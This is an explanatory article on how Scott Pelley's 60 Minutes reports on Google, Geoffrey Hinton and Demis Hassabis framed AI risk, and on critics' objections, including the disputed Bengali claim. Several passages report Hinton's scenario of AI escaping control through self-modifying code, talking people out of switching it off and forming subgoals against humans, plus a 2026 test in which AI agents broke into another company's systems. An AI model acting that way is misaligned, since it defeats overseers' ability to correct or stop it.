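# Scott Pelley's 60 Minutes reports on AI risk: how they framed it and what critics said

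## What did Scott Pelley report about AI, and when?

Scott Pelley, an American television journalist, made three reports on artificial intelligence between April 2023 and April 2025 for *60 Minutes*, the CBS network's weekly news programme. For the first, he reported from inside Google. For the second, he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible and who had begun to warn against it. For the third, he again interviewed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind.

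*60 Minutes* first aired on 24 September 1968, when the correspondent Harry Reasoner introduced it as "kind of a magazine for television", according to AP's *Whither ‘60 Minutes’?* (2026). A broadcast usually consists of a few unrelated stories, each with its own correspondent. Pelley joined in 2004 and also anchored the network's evening news from 2011 to 2017, according to the biography in CBS News' *A tech CEO who may hold the cards of our future*. CBS fired him on 2 June 2026, a day after what CBS News (2026) described as a confrontational exchange with the programme's new executive producer, Nick Bilton. Before he was fired, Pelley had accused the network's editor-in-chief, Bari Weiss, of "trying to kill 60 Minutes", according to CNN's *CBS News fires '60 Minutes' correspondent Scott Pelley* (2026).

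| Report | First broadcast | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 16 April 2023 | 9 July 2023 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 8 October 2023 | 16 June 2024, with updates |
| Demis Hassabis | 20 April 2025 | 3 August 2025 |

### Terms

Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave the usual definition of framing in 1993. To frame something is to select some parts of reality and make them more prominent, in a way that promotes a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. A frame need not contain anything false. A reporter who covers chatbots mainly as a threat to office jobs will lead viewers towards retraining and unemployment benefits, while one who covers them as machines that might escape their makers will lead viewers towards treaties and safety tests.

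A *language model*, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the idea on air by saying "peanut butter and" to Pelley and waiting for "jelly" (transcribed in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*). The program predicts one word after another in this way until its answer is complete.

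*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks. Most of the systems Pelley showed in 2023 did one or two things well, and he told viewers so, noting that the robots that played soccer could not write a grocery list. *Loss of control* is the possibility that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. Hinton said on *60 Minutes* that AI systems "might take over".

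### From Kai-Fu Lee to Demis Hassabis

In January 2019, before chatbots made AI famous, Pelley profiled Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google executive who ran a venture capital firm in Beijing. He opened by calling the technology "not as good as you hope and not as bad as you fear". The demonstrations in CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence* were modest. A face-recognition system put Pelley's age at 61, a few days too high, and mistook a gray suit for black clothes. Another system tracked schoolchildren's expressions to pick out those who were struggling or gifted.

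Lee's one alarming forecast was that AI could displace about 40 percent of the world's jobs in about 15 years. He did not expect AGI within 30 years and thought it might never arrive. His reasons were more about love, compassion and "the sanctity of our soul" than any particular technical barrier. Pelley was, if anything, more skeptical than Lee. He attributed the machines' success to the brute force of data and suggested that "intelligence" might be the wrong word for it.

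Four years later, Pelley used very different language. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine in February 2023, and Google had just responded with its own chatbot, Bard. *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) treated the *60 Minutes* interview with Google's chief executive as part of a publicity campaign by a worried and normally press-shy company.

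The Google report was double length, and its six interviewees all worked for Google: Pichai, Manyika, Hassabis, the vice presidents Sissie Hsiao and Raia Hadsell, and the robotics director Vincent Vanhoucke. Bard took up much of the first half. Pelley asked it to summarise the New Testament, which it did in 17 words and five seconds, and then to give a Latin version, which took four more seconds. He also asked it to finish the six-word story about unworn baby shoes often attributed to Hemingway. Bard wrote a story about infertility and miscarriage that left him, he said, close to speechless. When Manyika asked Bard about inflation, it recommended five books, but the *60 Minutes* team checked some days later and found that none of them existed.

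At DeepMind in London, Hadsell showed Pelley small robots playing soccer. Engineers had used motion capture to teach the AI program to move like a human, but its only instruction for the game was to score. It tried out moves for about two weeks, dropping those that failed and building on those that worked. Hassabis described AlphaZero, a chess program that starts with random moves and, after a day of playing itself, plays better than the world champion. He also described DeepMind's predictions of the structures of some 200 million proteins. In California, a robot fetched Pelley an apple. Pelley also told viewers that another Google program had picked up Bengali without training in it, a claim that AI researchers soon disputed.

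This first report dealt mostly with social dangers. Pelley and Pichai talked about jobs, false information, fake video and Google's incomplete understanding of its own systems. Pichai wanted regulation, laws against abuse and treaties between countries, and said such decisions were "not for a company to decide". The report barely mentioned loss of control, apart from a passing reference to people "who predict doom".

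Risk became the main subject six months later, in Pelley's report on Hinton. 60 Minutes' *AI “might take over” one day if it isn’t developed responsibly* (2023) was a single interview, listed at 13 minutes. Much of its illustration came from the Google visit, including Bard's baby shoes and the soccer robots. The report used the robots to explain how machines learn, although Hinton had nothing to do with them.

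The updated transcript in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023) sets out Hinton's reasoning, which was new. He told Pelley that people design the procedure by which a network learns but not the resulting network, and that they do not really understand how it works. He said such systems might escape control by writing code to modify themselves. Pelley objected that people could turn them off. Hinton answered that the machines would be able to talk people out of it, having learned persuasion from every novel and every work of Machiavelli. He did not explain why they would want to take over. "I'm not saying it will happen," he said, only that it was unclear whether anyone could stop them ever wanting to.

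The only new demonstration was a riddle that Hinton typed into GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In the riddle, some rooms are white, some blue and some yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting only the blue rooms and gave a warning about repainting the yellow ones, which Hinton had not thought of. He took this as proof that it understood. One good answer is weak evidence for that, though it fairly illustrated what had changed since 2019. Hinton recommended experiments to understand AI, government regulation, and a world treaty to ban military robots. The treaty seems out of place, since the takeover he had just described relied on persuasion rather than weapons.

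By the time Pelley returned to London in 2025, Hassabis had won a Nobel Prize for the protein work featured in the first report. This time the subject was AGI, which Hassabis expected in five to 10 years. In CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, the main demonstration is Project Astra, an assistant that could see through a camera and talk about what it saw. When Pelley showed it paintings, it identified them, answered questions, and made up a melancholy story about the woman in Edward Hopper's *Automat*, whom it named Eleanor. *60 Minutes* had chosen the pictures, which makes it less likely that the demonstration was rehearsed, but a famous Hopper is not a hard test for a program trained on material from the internet.

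Hassabis also expected a breakthrough in robotics within a couple of years, thought AI might help end disease within about a decade, and spoke of "radical abundance". He thought the AI systems of the time could not yet come up with a truly new question or hypothesis. His two main worries were people using AI to do harm and the difficulty of controlling systems as they become more powerful and autonomous. He wanted the leading companies and countries to coordinate on safety limits, and thought developers could teach AI values much as parents teach a child.

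Within about six years, Pelley's viewers heard one expert predict that AGI would arrive after 2049, if at all, and then another predict that it would arrive between 2030 and 2035. Neither forecast came with a calculation that viewers could check.

### Hinton's warning was already news

The two reports of 2023 fell in the year when the risks of AI became a subject for front pages and parliaments:

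- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **25 March:** CBS itself broadcast an interview with Hinton about the past, present and future of AI. The interviewer was Brook Silva-Braga, as the listing by CBS (2023) shows.
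- **16 April:** Pelley's Google report.
- **1 May:** *The New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- **16 May:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate powerful AI models.
- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Hassabis both signed it.
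- **8 October:** Pelley's Hinton report.
- **1–2 November:** Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.

Pelley's interview came five months after Hinton's resignation had made his fears world news, and more than six months after Hinton's first CBS interview that year. The University of Toronto, where Hinton is a professor emeritus, also treated his warnings as already public. U of T News' *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* (2023) refers to his decision "earlier this year" to sound the alarm.

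Surprisingly little of this sequence reached viewers. Pelley visited Google in the weeks around the pause letter, and the broadcast came more than three weeks after it, yet the transcript never mentions the letter and attributes the argument that the rush is too fast to unnamed "critics". The updated Hinton transcript leaves out the extinction statement. It also mentions that Hinton retired after "10 happy years at Google", but not the reason he had given for leaving. That reason would have helped viewers judge his credibility, since few people give up a senior post to criticise their own field, and the statement would have shown that others shared his concern.

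### Audiences

The October interview carried the warning to people who had missed it in the spring, though it broke no news. Any estimate of how many involves some guesswork, because Nielsen, which measures American television audiences, counts viewers for a whole broadcast rather than for each story.

The Google episode drew 7.376 million viewers, according to Herbert's *CBS, ’60 Minutes’ again get most weekly television viewership*. No other prime-time programme passed 7 million that week. The figure was a little low for *60 Minutes*, which averaged close to nine million viewers a week in the 2022–23 season, according to Fortune (2023). However, season averages often include people who watch a recording days later, and Herbert's figure does not.

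The Hinton episode did better, with 9.4 million viewers in the early count in TVLine's *Ratings*. The schedule is a likelier explanation for the difference than Hinton, since in autumn CBS often shows football just before *60 Minutes*. A week later, Pelley interviewed President Biden about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, and Adweek reported an audience of only 7.3 million, though a sitting president in the second week of a war was surely at least as big a draw as Hinton.

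The evidence for how many people watched the Hassabis report on 20 April 2025 is only indirect. *CBS News Flagship ’60 Minutes’ Closes 2024-2025 Season* (Lewis, 2025) reports an average of 8.32 million viewers over the season's 27 broadcasts, but The TV Ratings Guide (2025) lists 5.67 million for 6 April, two Sundays earlier. The Hassabis audience was probably closer to the lower figure because 20 April was Easter Sunday.

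None of these figures includes repeats or people who watched on YouTube and social media. The online audience may be large. CBS News' *About Us* claims more than 2.5 billion video views on social media for *60 Minutes* in the 2025–26 season, but that total covers all of the programme's stories, and the season began after the last of the three AI reports had been repeated.

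## How did the reports make AI seem both wonderful and dangerous?

All three reports alternated between presenting AI as wonderful and presenting it as dangerous. Pelley began the Google report by telling viewers that people might look back on their own time as the moment when AI transformed civilization, as fire, agriculture and electricity had. In the CBS News transcript, he adds almost at once that chatbots speak with "creativity, truth, error and lies" and that, according to Pichai, AI will be "as good or as evil as human nature allows".

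### Wonder beside peril

Much of the opening comparison came from Google. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, pointed out the day after the broadcast that Pichai had called AI more profound than electricity or fire at a company meeting in 2018. Pichai had also said then that fire "kills people, too", but that people had learned to harness it. Pelley added agriculture to the comparison. The comparison is hard to test, but it isn't foolish, since a technology that can write and program could change most kinds of work. However, people had long experience of what fire, farming and electricity could do, while Pelley was introducing a chatbot that Google had released a few weeks earlier.

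The scenes with Bard astonish more than they explain, largely because of their order. Viewers heard Pelley's verdict, "Confounding, absolutely confounding", before they saw anything that Bard had written. He then told them that Bard appeared to possess "the sum of human knowledge", with microchips more than 100,000 times faster than the brain. The New Testament came next, then the story about the baby shoes, then the same story in verse, with the line "she knew her baby's soul would always be alive". Pelley found a "breathtaking insight into the mystery of faith" in this. He asked how it was possible only after these demonstrations, and Manyika then explained next-word prediction, using peanut butter as his example.

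"But it doesn't feel like that," Pelley went on, and he quoted Bard's statement that it helped people "because it makes me happy". When he asked about sentience, Manyika said flatly, "There's nobody there." Manyika explained that a program that learns from novels and other human writing will sometimes behave as if somebody were behind it. Pelley deserves credit for raising the point and broadcasting the answer. Later in the report, however, he returned to the story and asked how Bard could write about pain and redemption if it was only looking for the next right word. Pichai replied that some people thought such programs merely repeated what they had seen online, while others saw creativity and reasoning, and he recommended humility. This exchange made next-word prediction sound more like one side of a debate than an explanation.

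Many people were just as amazed when they first used a chatbot, but Pelley's evidence was weaker than his reaction suggested. The six-word story is famous, and the training data of a program trained on much of the internet probably included many attempts to continue it. The line about the baby's soul resembles the wording of a condolence card. The claim about the chips' speed is also doubtful. *The AI revolution*, CBS News' companion article, describes them as 100 times faster than the brain, while the transcript gives a figure of 100,000, and neither specifies what kind of speed.

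Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, found the programme "painful to watch". According to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023), she complained that it invited viewers to imagine Bard as "something like a person", whose behaviour society has to live with or patiently improve, and so let Google avoid responsibility for its product. Pelley's wording supports her complaint, since he called being confidently wrong a "very human trait" and said that the chess program AlphaZero had "dreamed up" a strategy.

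Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, blamed Google more directly. Responding to the claim about Bengali, she wrote in a tweet quoted by BuzzFeed News that spreading a belief in "magic" properties to millions of people served Google's public relations. In the baby-shoes scene, however, the reporter played up the magic while the Google executive tried to temper it.

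The oddest mixture of wonder and menace came when a robot fetched Pelley an apple. "Now that humans have pulled the forbidden fruit of artificial knowledge," he said, and, after thanking the robot, "we start the genesis of a new humanity". The line is a pun and may not bear much interpretation, but it reasonably suggests that people cannot unlearn how to build AI. In the Bible, though, Adam and Eve lose paradise for eating the fruit, and Pelley didn't say what the equivalent loss would be. He asked Manyika only whether AI diminished humanity, and Manyika didn't think so.

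Pelley used the baby shoes again in October, this time without Manyika's denial. In the updated Hinton transcript from CBS News, the story leads into a statement that chatbots "are said to be" programs that just predict the next word. Hinton then called it "crazy" to conclude that they were not intelligent. He argued that accurate prediction requires understanding. For example, a program that has to supply the last word of "seventeen times three is" will do best if it can multiply. This is a serious argument, and letting viewers hear it next to Manyika's would have been fairer to both men.

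Hinton also said that AI systems had experiences of their own "in the same sense as people do", although he thought they probably lacked much self-awareness. Hassabis was more careful in 2025, saying that no current system felt self-aware to him but that self-awareness might arise without anyone aiming for it, according to 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind on what’s next for Gemini, AGI, and AI self-awareness*. He added that a machine might behave exactly like a conscious person without having the same sensations, because it runs on silicon rather than "our squishy brains".

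That caution would have been useful in the demonstrations. Project Astra greeted Pelley with "It's nice to see you again", and its story about Hopper's lonely woman affected him much as the baby shoes had. TechRadar's *3 things we learned from this interview with Google Deepmind's CEO* describes him as impressed by how articulate and insightful it was. Over three broadcasts, viewers heard "nobody there", "in the same sense as people do" and "theoretically it's possible". Pelley never told them that his experts disagreed about the question, which remains open in late 2026.

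### The black box

Pichai told Pelley that people in the field call a system like Bard a "black box" because they cannot fully tell why it gives a particular answer or gets something wrong. Pelley asked why Google had "turned it loose on society" if it did not fully understand the system. Pichai answered that nobody fully understands the human mind either.

Bender called Pichai's comparison with the human mind a "rhetorical sleight of hand", since companies do not release human minds onto the market. A narrower version of his point is defensible, because people trust one another without knowing any neuroscience, and doctors used some good drugs long before anyone knew how they worked. But drugs go through trials, and people have track records and can go to prison. Pichai's comparison does not include an equivalent reason to trust a chatbot.

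He had already given Pelley a better answer when he said that Google had launched Bard as a limited experiment and was holding back more advanced versions for testing. That answer also makes Bender's phrase for such products, "unscoped, untested systems", look too strong. Pelley could have asked what the tests were and what result would have stopped the launch, but he returned to the baby shoes.

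The phrase "black box" can also be applied too broadly. A company may be unable to explain how its program produced a sentence but still be able to find out what text it trained the program on. Mitchell suspected that Google preferred not to check what was in that text.

Hinton explained the problem much better by distinguishing the learning procedure that people design from the network it produces. He compared designing the procedure to designing the principle of evolution. Pelley used the soccer robots to show the procedure at work. When a robot scores, a signal travels back through the layers of the network and strengthens the connections that led to the goal, while failures weaken the connections responsible.

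A language model learns in a similar way from its guesses at the next word. After each batch of guesses, the training program slightly adjusts the connections to make the right words more likely, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers write the rule for the adjustments, but nobody chooses the final strengths of the connections. Hinton said the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections. The model isn't strictly a black box, because its makers can read the strength of every connection, but they don't know what most of the connections do.

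Pichai and Hinton both said that people understood these networks no better than they understood a brain, but Pichai was defending a product launch, while Hinton was describing the size of the problem.

The reporting had lost some of this clarity by 2025. In its companion article to the Hassabis report, CBS News wrote that programs go out onto the internet for months "to learn for themselves" and come back with unexpected skills. In reality, companies collect the data and run the training. Hassabis's explanation in the same article is closer to Hinton's. He said that developers do not program in what a system learns from its data, so new abilities can emerge.

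Researchers have since learned more about how such models work. In March 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traced some of the internal steps behind the answers of one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often identified possible rhyme words before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed one of those words inside the network, the model wrote a line that ended differently. That fits Hinton's view that predicting the next word can involve much more than the phrase suggests. But the method gave the team a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

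Pichai was therefore right that understanding of AI was improving, though Pelley had good reason to be uneasy about how little researchers understood. Hassabis still listed interpreting what AI systems do as an unsolved problem in 2025, in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. In late 2026, researchers can explain more of a model's behaviour than they could in 2023, but nobody can inspect its connections and predict everything it will do.

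### The godfather

Pelley told viewers in October 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton was the person to thank "whether you think artificial intelligence will save the world or end it." Hinton was already known as the "Godfather of AI," a nickname he had earned. He had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind modern AI.

The rest of the portrait was largely biography. Hinton's doctoral adviser told him to drop neural networks before they ruined his career. His relatives included George Boole, whose logic underlies computing, and George Everest, after whom the mountain is named. His father, an authority on beetles, used to tell him as he left for school that when he was twice his father's age, he might be half as good. After his father died, Hinton found the study lined with boxes of papers on beetles and, near the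 door, a smaller box marked "Not insects" that held everything about the family. When Pelley asked when he had realised that he was right about neural networks and nearly everyone else was wrong, Hinton said he had always thought he was right.

These are good stories, and they also make the warning more persuasive. Because Hinton was right when nearly everyone doubted him, he sounds as if he might be right again. His record is strong evidence that he understands how networks learn, but weaker evidence that he can predict what goals machines will have or how companies and governments will behave. His forecasts have also been wrong before. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within about five years, yet seven years later he told Pelley only that AI was "comparable" with them.

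The comparison with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and later opposed the hydrogen bomb, fits in that both men warned about something they had helped create. But Oppenheimer set out to make a weapon, and it worked as intended, while Hinton set out to understand the brain and came to fear that the resulting machines would act on their own. The comparison therefore fits the ban on military robots that Hinton recommended better than it fits the risk of an AI takeover. Pelley also reported that Hinton had no regrets, although Hinton had told *The New York Times* in May that a part of him regretted his life's work.

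Pelley often gave his subjects grand titles, which gave viewers a reason to listen to a stranger. In 2019 he introduced Kai-Fu Lee as "the oracle of AI", according to the CBS News transcript. In 2025 he called Hassabis "a genius who may hold the cards of our future", following an anecdote about poker in the opening, which appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial intelligence could end disease, lead to “radical abundance”*. Calling Lee an oracle suggests that he need not explain his predictions, and the description of Hassabis suggests that he alone decides what in fact depends on rival companies, thousands of engineers and several governments.

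CBS News was still using the nickname in November 2026, when *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* listed Bengio, Hinton and LeCun as the three "godfathers" of AI. Naming all three gives credit more fairly than Pelley's opening line did, and it also makes the nickname a weaker reason to believe any one of them, because LeCun rejects the fear of an AI takeover.

### How machines "might take over"

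Hinton first argued on air that the machines understand, and offered the riddle about the painted rooms as evidence. He then said they might learn better than people do. He reasoned that a chatbot has about a trillion connections and a brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot knows far more, so it must have a better way of getting knowledge into its connections. The argument is ingenious, but it ignores how much text the chatbot needs. A chatbot trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount. By that measure, people learn much more efficiently. Hinton still thought AI might reason better than people within five years.

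He then turned to control and described two dangers, self-modifying code and persuasion. Both depend on circumstances as well as intelligence. Whether a system can rewrite its own code depends partly on what its makers let it access, which is a matter of ordinary computer security. To avoid being switched off through persuasion, a system would have to persuade whoever controls the switch, though not everybody.

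The weakest part of the case for danger was the machines' motive. Hinton had no real answer on air when Pelley asked why they would want to take over, but he has since given one. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton now argues an AI system might derive subgoals that make it "want to get rid of people", because its main concern is to achieve whatever goal it has. Even if nobody gives it a wish for power, a system that pursues almost any goal will do better if it stays switched on and has more resources, and people who might interfere are an obstacle. AI safety researchers had made this argument for more than a decade before 2023, and a sentence or two of it would have answered Pelley's question.

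Hinton called a takeover a possibility and gave no odds on air. Neither the Google transcript nor the updated Hinton transcript contains the word "extinction". Pelley spoke of people who "predict doom" and of AI that might "end" the world. Hinton spoke of machines taking over, which could mean anything from humanity's death to people no longer being in charge, and viewers had to work out the outcome for themselves. In CBS News' companion article, *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, Hinton recommends "quite a lot of awe" and only "a little tiny bit of dread". This is much gentler than the transcript, where he says that people must not get it wrong.

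### From alarm to "radical abundance"

Entman's four parts of a frame make the three broadcasts easier to compare.

| | Google, April 2023 | Hinton, October 2023 | Hassabis, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI develops faster than society adapts | Machines smarter than people might take over | People may misuse AI or lose control of it |
| Cause | Competition, and systems that nobody fully understands | Networks that learn what nobody designed | Bad actors, growing autonomy and a race between companies |
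| Judgment | Unsettling, with Google in the "optimistic middle" | Great benefits, but no room for error | Enormous benefits if limits hold |
| Remedy | Gradual release, laws and treaties | Experiments, regulation and a ban on military robots | Guardrails, coordination and teaching AI values |

The biggest change is in how manageable the danger seems. Hinton told Pelley that he could not see a path that guaranteed safety. Eighteen months later, viewers heard about the end of disease, "radical abundance", and guardrails that would control the systems. Hassabis still worried on air that competition could become a "race to the bottom for safety", according to VentureBeat (2025), but he made the remedy sound familiar by comparing giving AI values to teaching a child.

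Hinton's account of the black box is the best objection to comparing AI training with raising a child. Parents and children are both human, and over the years parents can usually tell whether their children have learned a lesson. Developers can train a system to behave well in the cases they test, but if they do not know what the network has learned, they cannot be sure how it will behave in other cases.

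International coordination on AI was also uncertain. Two months before the broadcast, Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that international agreement seemed "very difficult for the world to do" and that the weak cooperation on climate "doesn't bode well". The United States and Britain had just refused to sign a statement on AI at a summit in Paris. Pelley's report would have been better if it had included some of this pessimism.

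The mood probably changed more because of the choice of guest than because of any new evidence that AI had become safer. Hinton had left Google and was free to say that he didn't know what to do, while Hassabis was still building the technology. Hassabis has since continued to talk about both the promise and the danger of AI. He told Fortune (2026) that a "new golden era of discovery" could arrive in 10 to 15 years, after a turbulent transition, and in a conversation published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) he warned again of a race to the bottom.

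Later events have supported the mood of Pelley's reports more than the evidence he showed. AI systems are now far more capable than Bard, so a viewer who took the baby shoes scene as a sign of great changes was better prepared than one who dismissed it as autocomplete, even though the scene proved little. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test, which made loss of control a practical worry, though it was a long way from a takeover. By September, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) described a surge in fears that AI would wipe out humanity. That month CBS News broadcast *AI risks*, which included Hinton as a guest and the AI researcher Andrew Ng on whether to take such threats seriously. Hinton had told Pelley that AI might reason better than people by 2028, a guess that sounded bold then but now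 looks rather cautious.

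## Did Google's AI teach itself a language it had never seen?

It did not. The program had trained on a good deal of Bengali, as Google's researchers had reported a year before the broadcast. Its skill at translating Bengali was still surprising, though, and some of Pelley's critics explained it away too quickly.

Pelley used Bengali to illustrate what he called the most mysterious issue in AI, which is that systems acquire skills nobody expected. In the CBS News transcript, he said that a Google program adapted on its own after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". Manyika added that after "very few amounts of prompting" it could "translate all of Bengali", and that Google was trying to reach a thousand languages. Pichai's remarks about the black box came next.

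The idea that the program had never seen Bengali came from Pelley's narration, not from anything Manyika said on air. *60 Minutes* tweeted that a program "spoke in a foreign language it was never trained to know". Al-Sibai (2023), in *Google Surprised When Experimental AI Learns Language It Was Never Trained On*, quoted the tweet and compared the program to "a human possessed". Its title replaced "trained to know" with "trained on", which is a much stronger claim.

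### The Bengali in the training data

Pelley did not name the AI program. A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that it was PaLM, a language model whose technology Google later used in Bard. Margaret Mitchell pointed to Google's 2022 paper introducing PaLM. According to BuzzFeed News, the paper lists Bengali as 0.026 percent of the training data.

Bengali's 0.026 percent share of PaLM's training data comes to about 203 million of the 780 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The Daily Beast gives roughly 194 million, also from Google's paper. The difference is probably due to computer code, which made up 5 percent of the data. Without the code, 0.026 percent is about 193 million tokens. Fox News put Bengali's share at 0.006 percent, which is probably a mistake, since that would be only 47 million tokens.

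Bengali made up only about one in 4,000 of PaLM's training tokens, but that was still 194 million tokens. Even if PaLM split each Bengali word into five tokens, that would make nearly 40 million words, or about 400 long novels. As Mitchell pointed out, a model trained on that much Bengali will naturally answer a Bengali prompt in Bengali. Emily Bender thought Google had created the mystery itself. Bjarnason (2023), in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, quotes her remark that "if you create ignorance about the training data", the system's performance will of course be surprising.

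Bender also objected to the phrase "all of Bengali", asking what it meant and how anyone had tested it. No test could cover every sentence, dialect and subject in a language with well over 200 million speakers. Researchers can only measure how well a program translates a particular set of sentences, and Manyika did not mention any such result.

### Google's reply

Google denied ever saying that PaLM had no training in Bengali. Its spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that Google had trained the model on "basic sentence completion" in many languages, including English and Bengali. He said Google had not trained it to translate between languages, to respond in a question-and-answer format, or to translate information across languages while answering. Post said PaLM had learned these abilities "on its own", which he called "an impressive achievement".

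This defends Google but not Pelley. The words "not trained to know" can just about mean that nobody set out to teach PaLM Bengali, but few viewers would have understood them that way. If Google had told *60 Minutes* before the broadcast what Post told BuzzFeed News after it, Pelley could have said just as briefly that the program learned to translate Bengali although nobody had trained it to translate, which would still have been interesting.

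At Google's developer conference in 2022, Pichai had gone further than Post, saying that "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Conventional translation programs learn from millions of parallel sentences, which are sentences paired with their translations. If Pichai was right, PaLM must have learned how the two languages correspond from separate collections of English and Bengali text, which would be remarkable.

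### Thirty million accidental translations

Researchers tested Pichai's claim within weeks of the broadcast, although they were not responding to it. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster searched PaLM's training data for translations included by accident. Cherry and Foster worked at Google.

The team used a program that labels the language of each token to find passages containing both English and one of 44 other languages. They then read 100 English–French passages. Five had been misidentified, and more than half mixed the languages without translating anything, for example by citing French book titles. Others contained translations, such as a mathematics abstract in both languages. To count these automatically, the team used a second program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. If the lists for an English sentence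 and a foreign one were similar enough, the team counted the two sentences as a translation pair.

About 1.4 percent of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34 percent contained at least one translated sentence. The team found more than 30 million translation pairs, including some in every language they studied.

They also tested PaLM on 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia. They scored its translations into English with BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how many words and short runs of words a machine's translation shares with a human one. The table compares Bengali with French, the best-represented foreign language in the data.

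| | Bengali | French |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in that language alone | 826,933 | 109,994,921 |
| Passages that mix it with English | 64,012 | 6,743,637 |
| Passages with at least one translated sentence | 16,138 | 1,929,032 |
| Translation pairs | 43,046 | 6,618,381 |
| BLEU into English, no examples in the prompt | 30.8 | 44.9 |
| BLEU into English, five examples in the prompt | 35.4 | 47.2 |

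Pichai was wrong about the parallel sentences, though he may well have believed what he said, since nobody had deliberately added them to the training data. The automatic count surely includes some errors, and Briakou and colleagues expected their tools to be less reliable for less common languages. But his statement would be true only if all 43,046 Bengali pairs were errors. The team also trained a conventional translation program on only the French pairs, and it did almost as well as one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard research collection.

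The scores also indicate how well PaLM could translate "all of Bengali." It translated Bengali into English fairly well, but clearly less well than it translated French. When asked to translate into Bengali with a simple prompt and no examples, it wrote in Bengali only about two-thirds of the time and otherwise used the wrong language. With five examples it wrote in Bengali every time, which fits Manyika's remark about a little prompting, though each example was itself a sentence with its translation.

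To test whether the accidental translations mattered, the team trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without them, replacing the passages that contained translations with other bilingual text. These versions came in two sizes, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable connections in a network. PaLM itself has 540 billion. For French, German, Spanish and Italian, removing the translations lowered the smaller model's average score into English by 7.4 BLEU, from 12.5 to 5.1. The larger model's score fell by only 1.8 when it had no examples to follow and 3.0 when it had five. In Bengali, the larger model's score with five examples fell from 5.8 to 2.8, but both scores are too low to be useful.

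Larger models therefore seem to depend less on ready-made translations. That supports Google's case, but the team ran the experiment only on two small models, which are weak evidence about one with 540 billion parameters.

They also trained models after removing nearly all the text in other languages, which comes closest to testing what Pelley described. The 8-billion-parameter model could still translate somewhat, but only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Some foreign text had probably slipped past the filters, and related languages share many words. Bengali has its own script, so a model trained this way would have had very little to learn it from.

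Mitchell was right on the main point, and the claim that viewers heard was false. Google was still right that PaLM learned to translate without anyone setting it that task, and that it did so from surprisingly little Bengali. The data had about 133 times as many passages in French as in Bengali, yet PaLM's French score with five examples was only a third higher. Mitchell's point about prompting explains why PaLM answered in Bengali, but not why it could translate. The Daily Beast was too dismissive when it wrote that the program had not taught itself a new skill.

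Mitchell also said that an AI system could not speak a language well without having had access to it. A later Google experiment came closer to what Pelley described. In 2024, the company reported that its model Gemini 1.5 could translate into Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, after researchers put a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences into the prompt. The result still supports Mitchell, because the model needed the book.

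### Are emergent abilities real?

Pelley called skills like PaLM's Bengali "emergent properties". Researchers more often call them "emergent abilities" but disagree about what the term means. In an influential 2022 paper, Jason Wei and colleagues, many of them at Google, defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have but smaller models lack, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. By that definition, an ability can be emergent even if the training data contains many relevant examples.

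Twelve days after the broadcast, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued that many of these sudden jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-symbol answer only if every symbol is right. A model that gets each symbol right with probability *p* will get the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰, if its errors are independent. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1 percent to 11 percent to 60 percent, so steady improvement in the model can look like a sudden jump in its test results.

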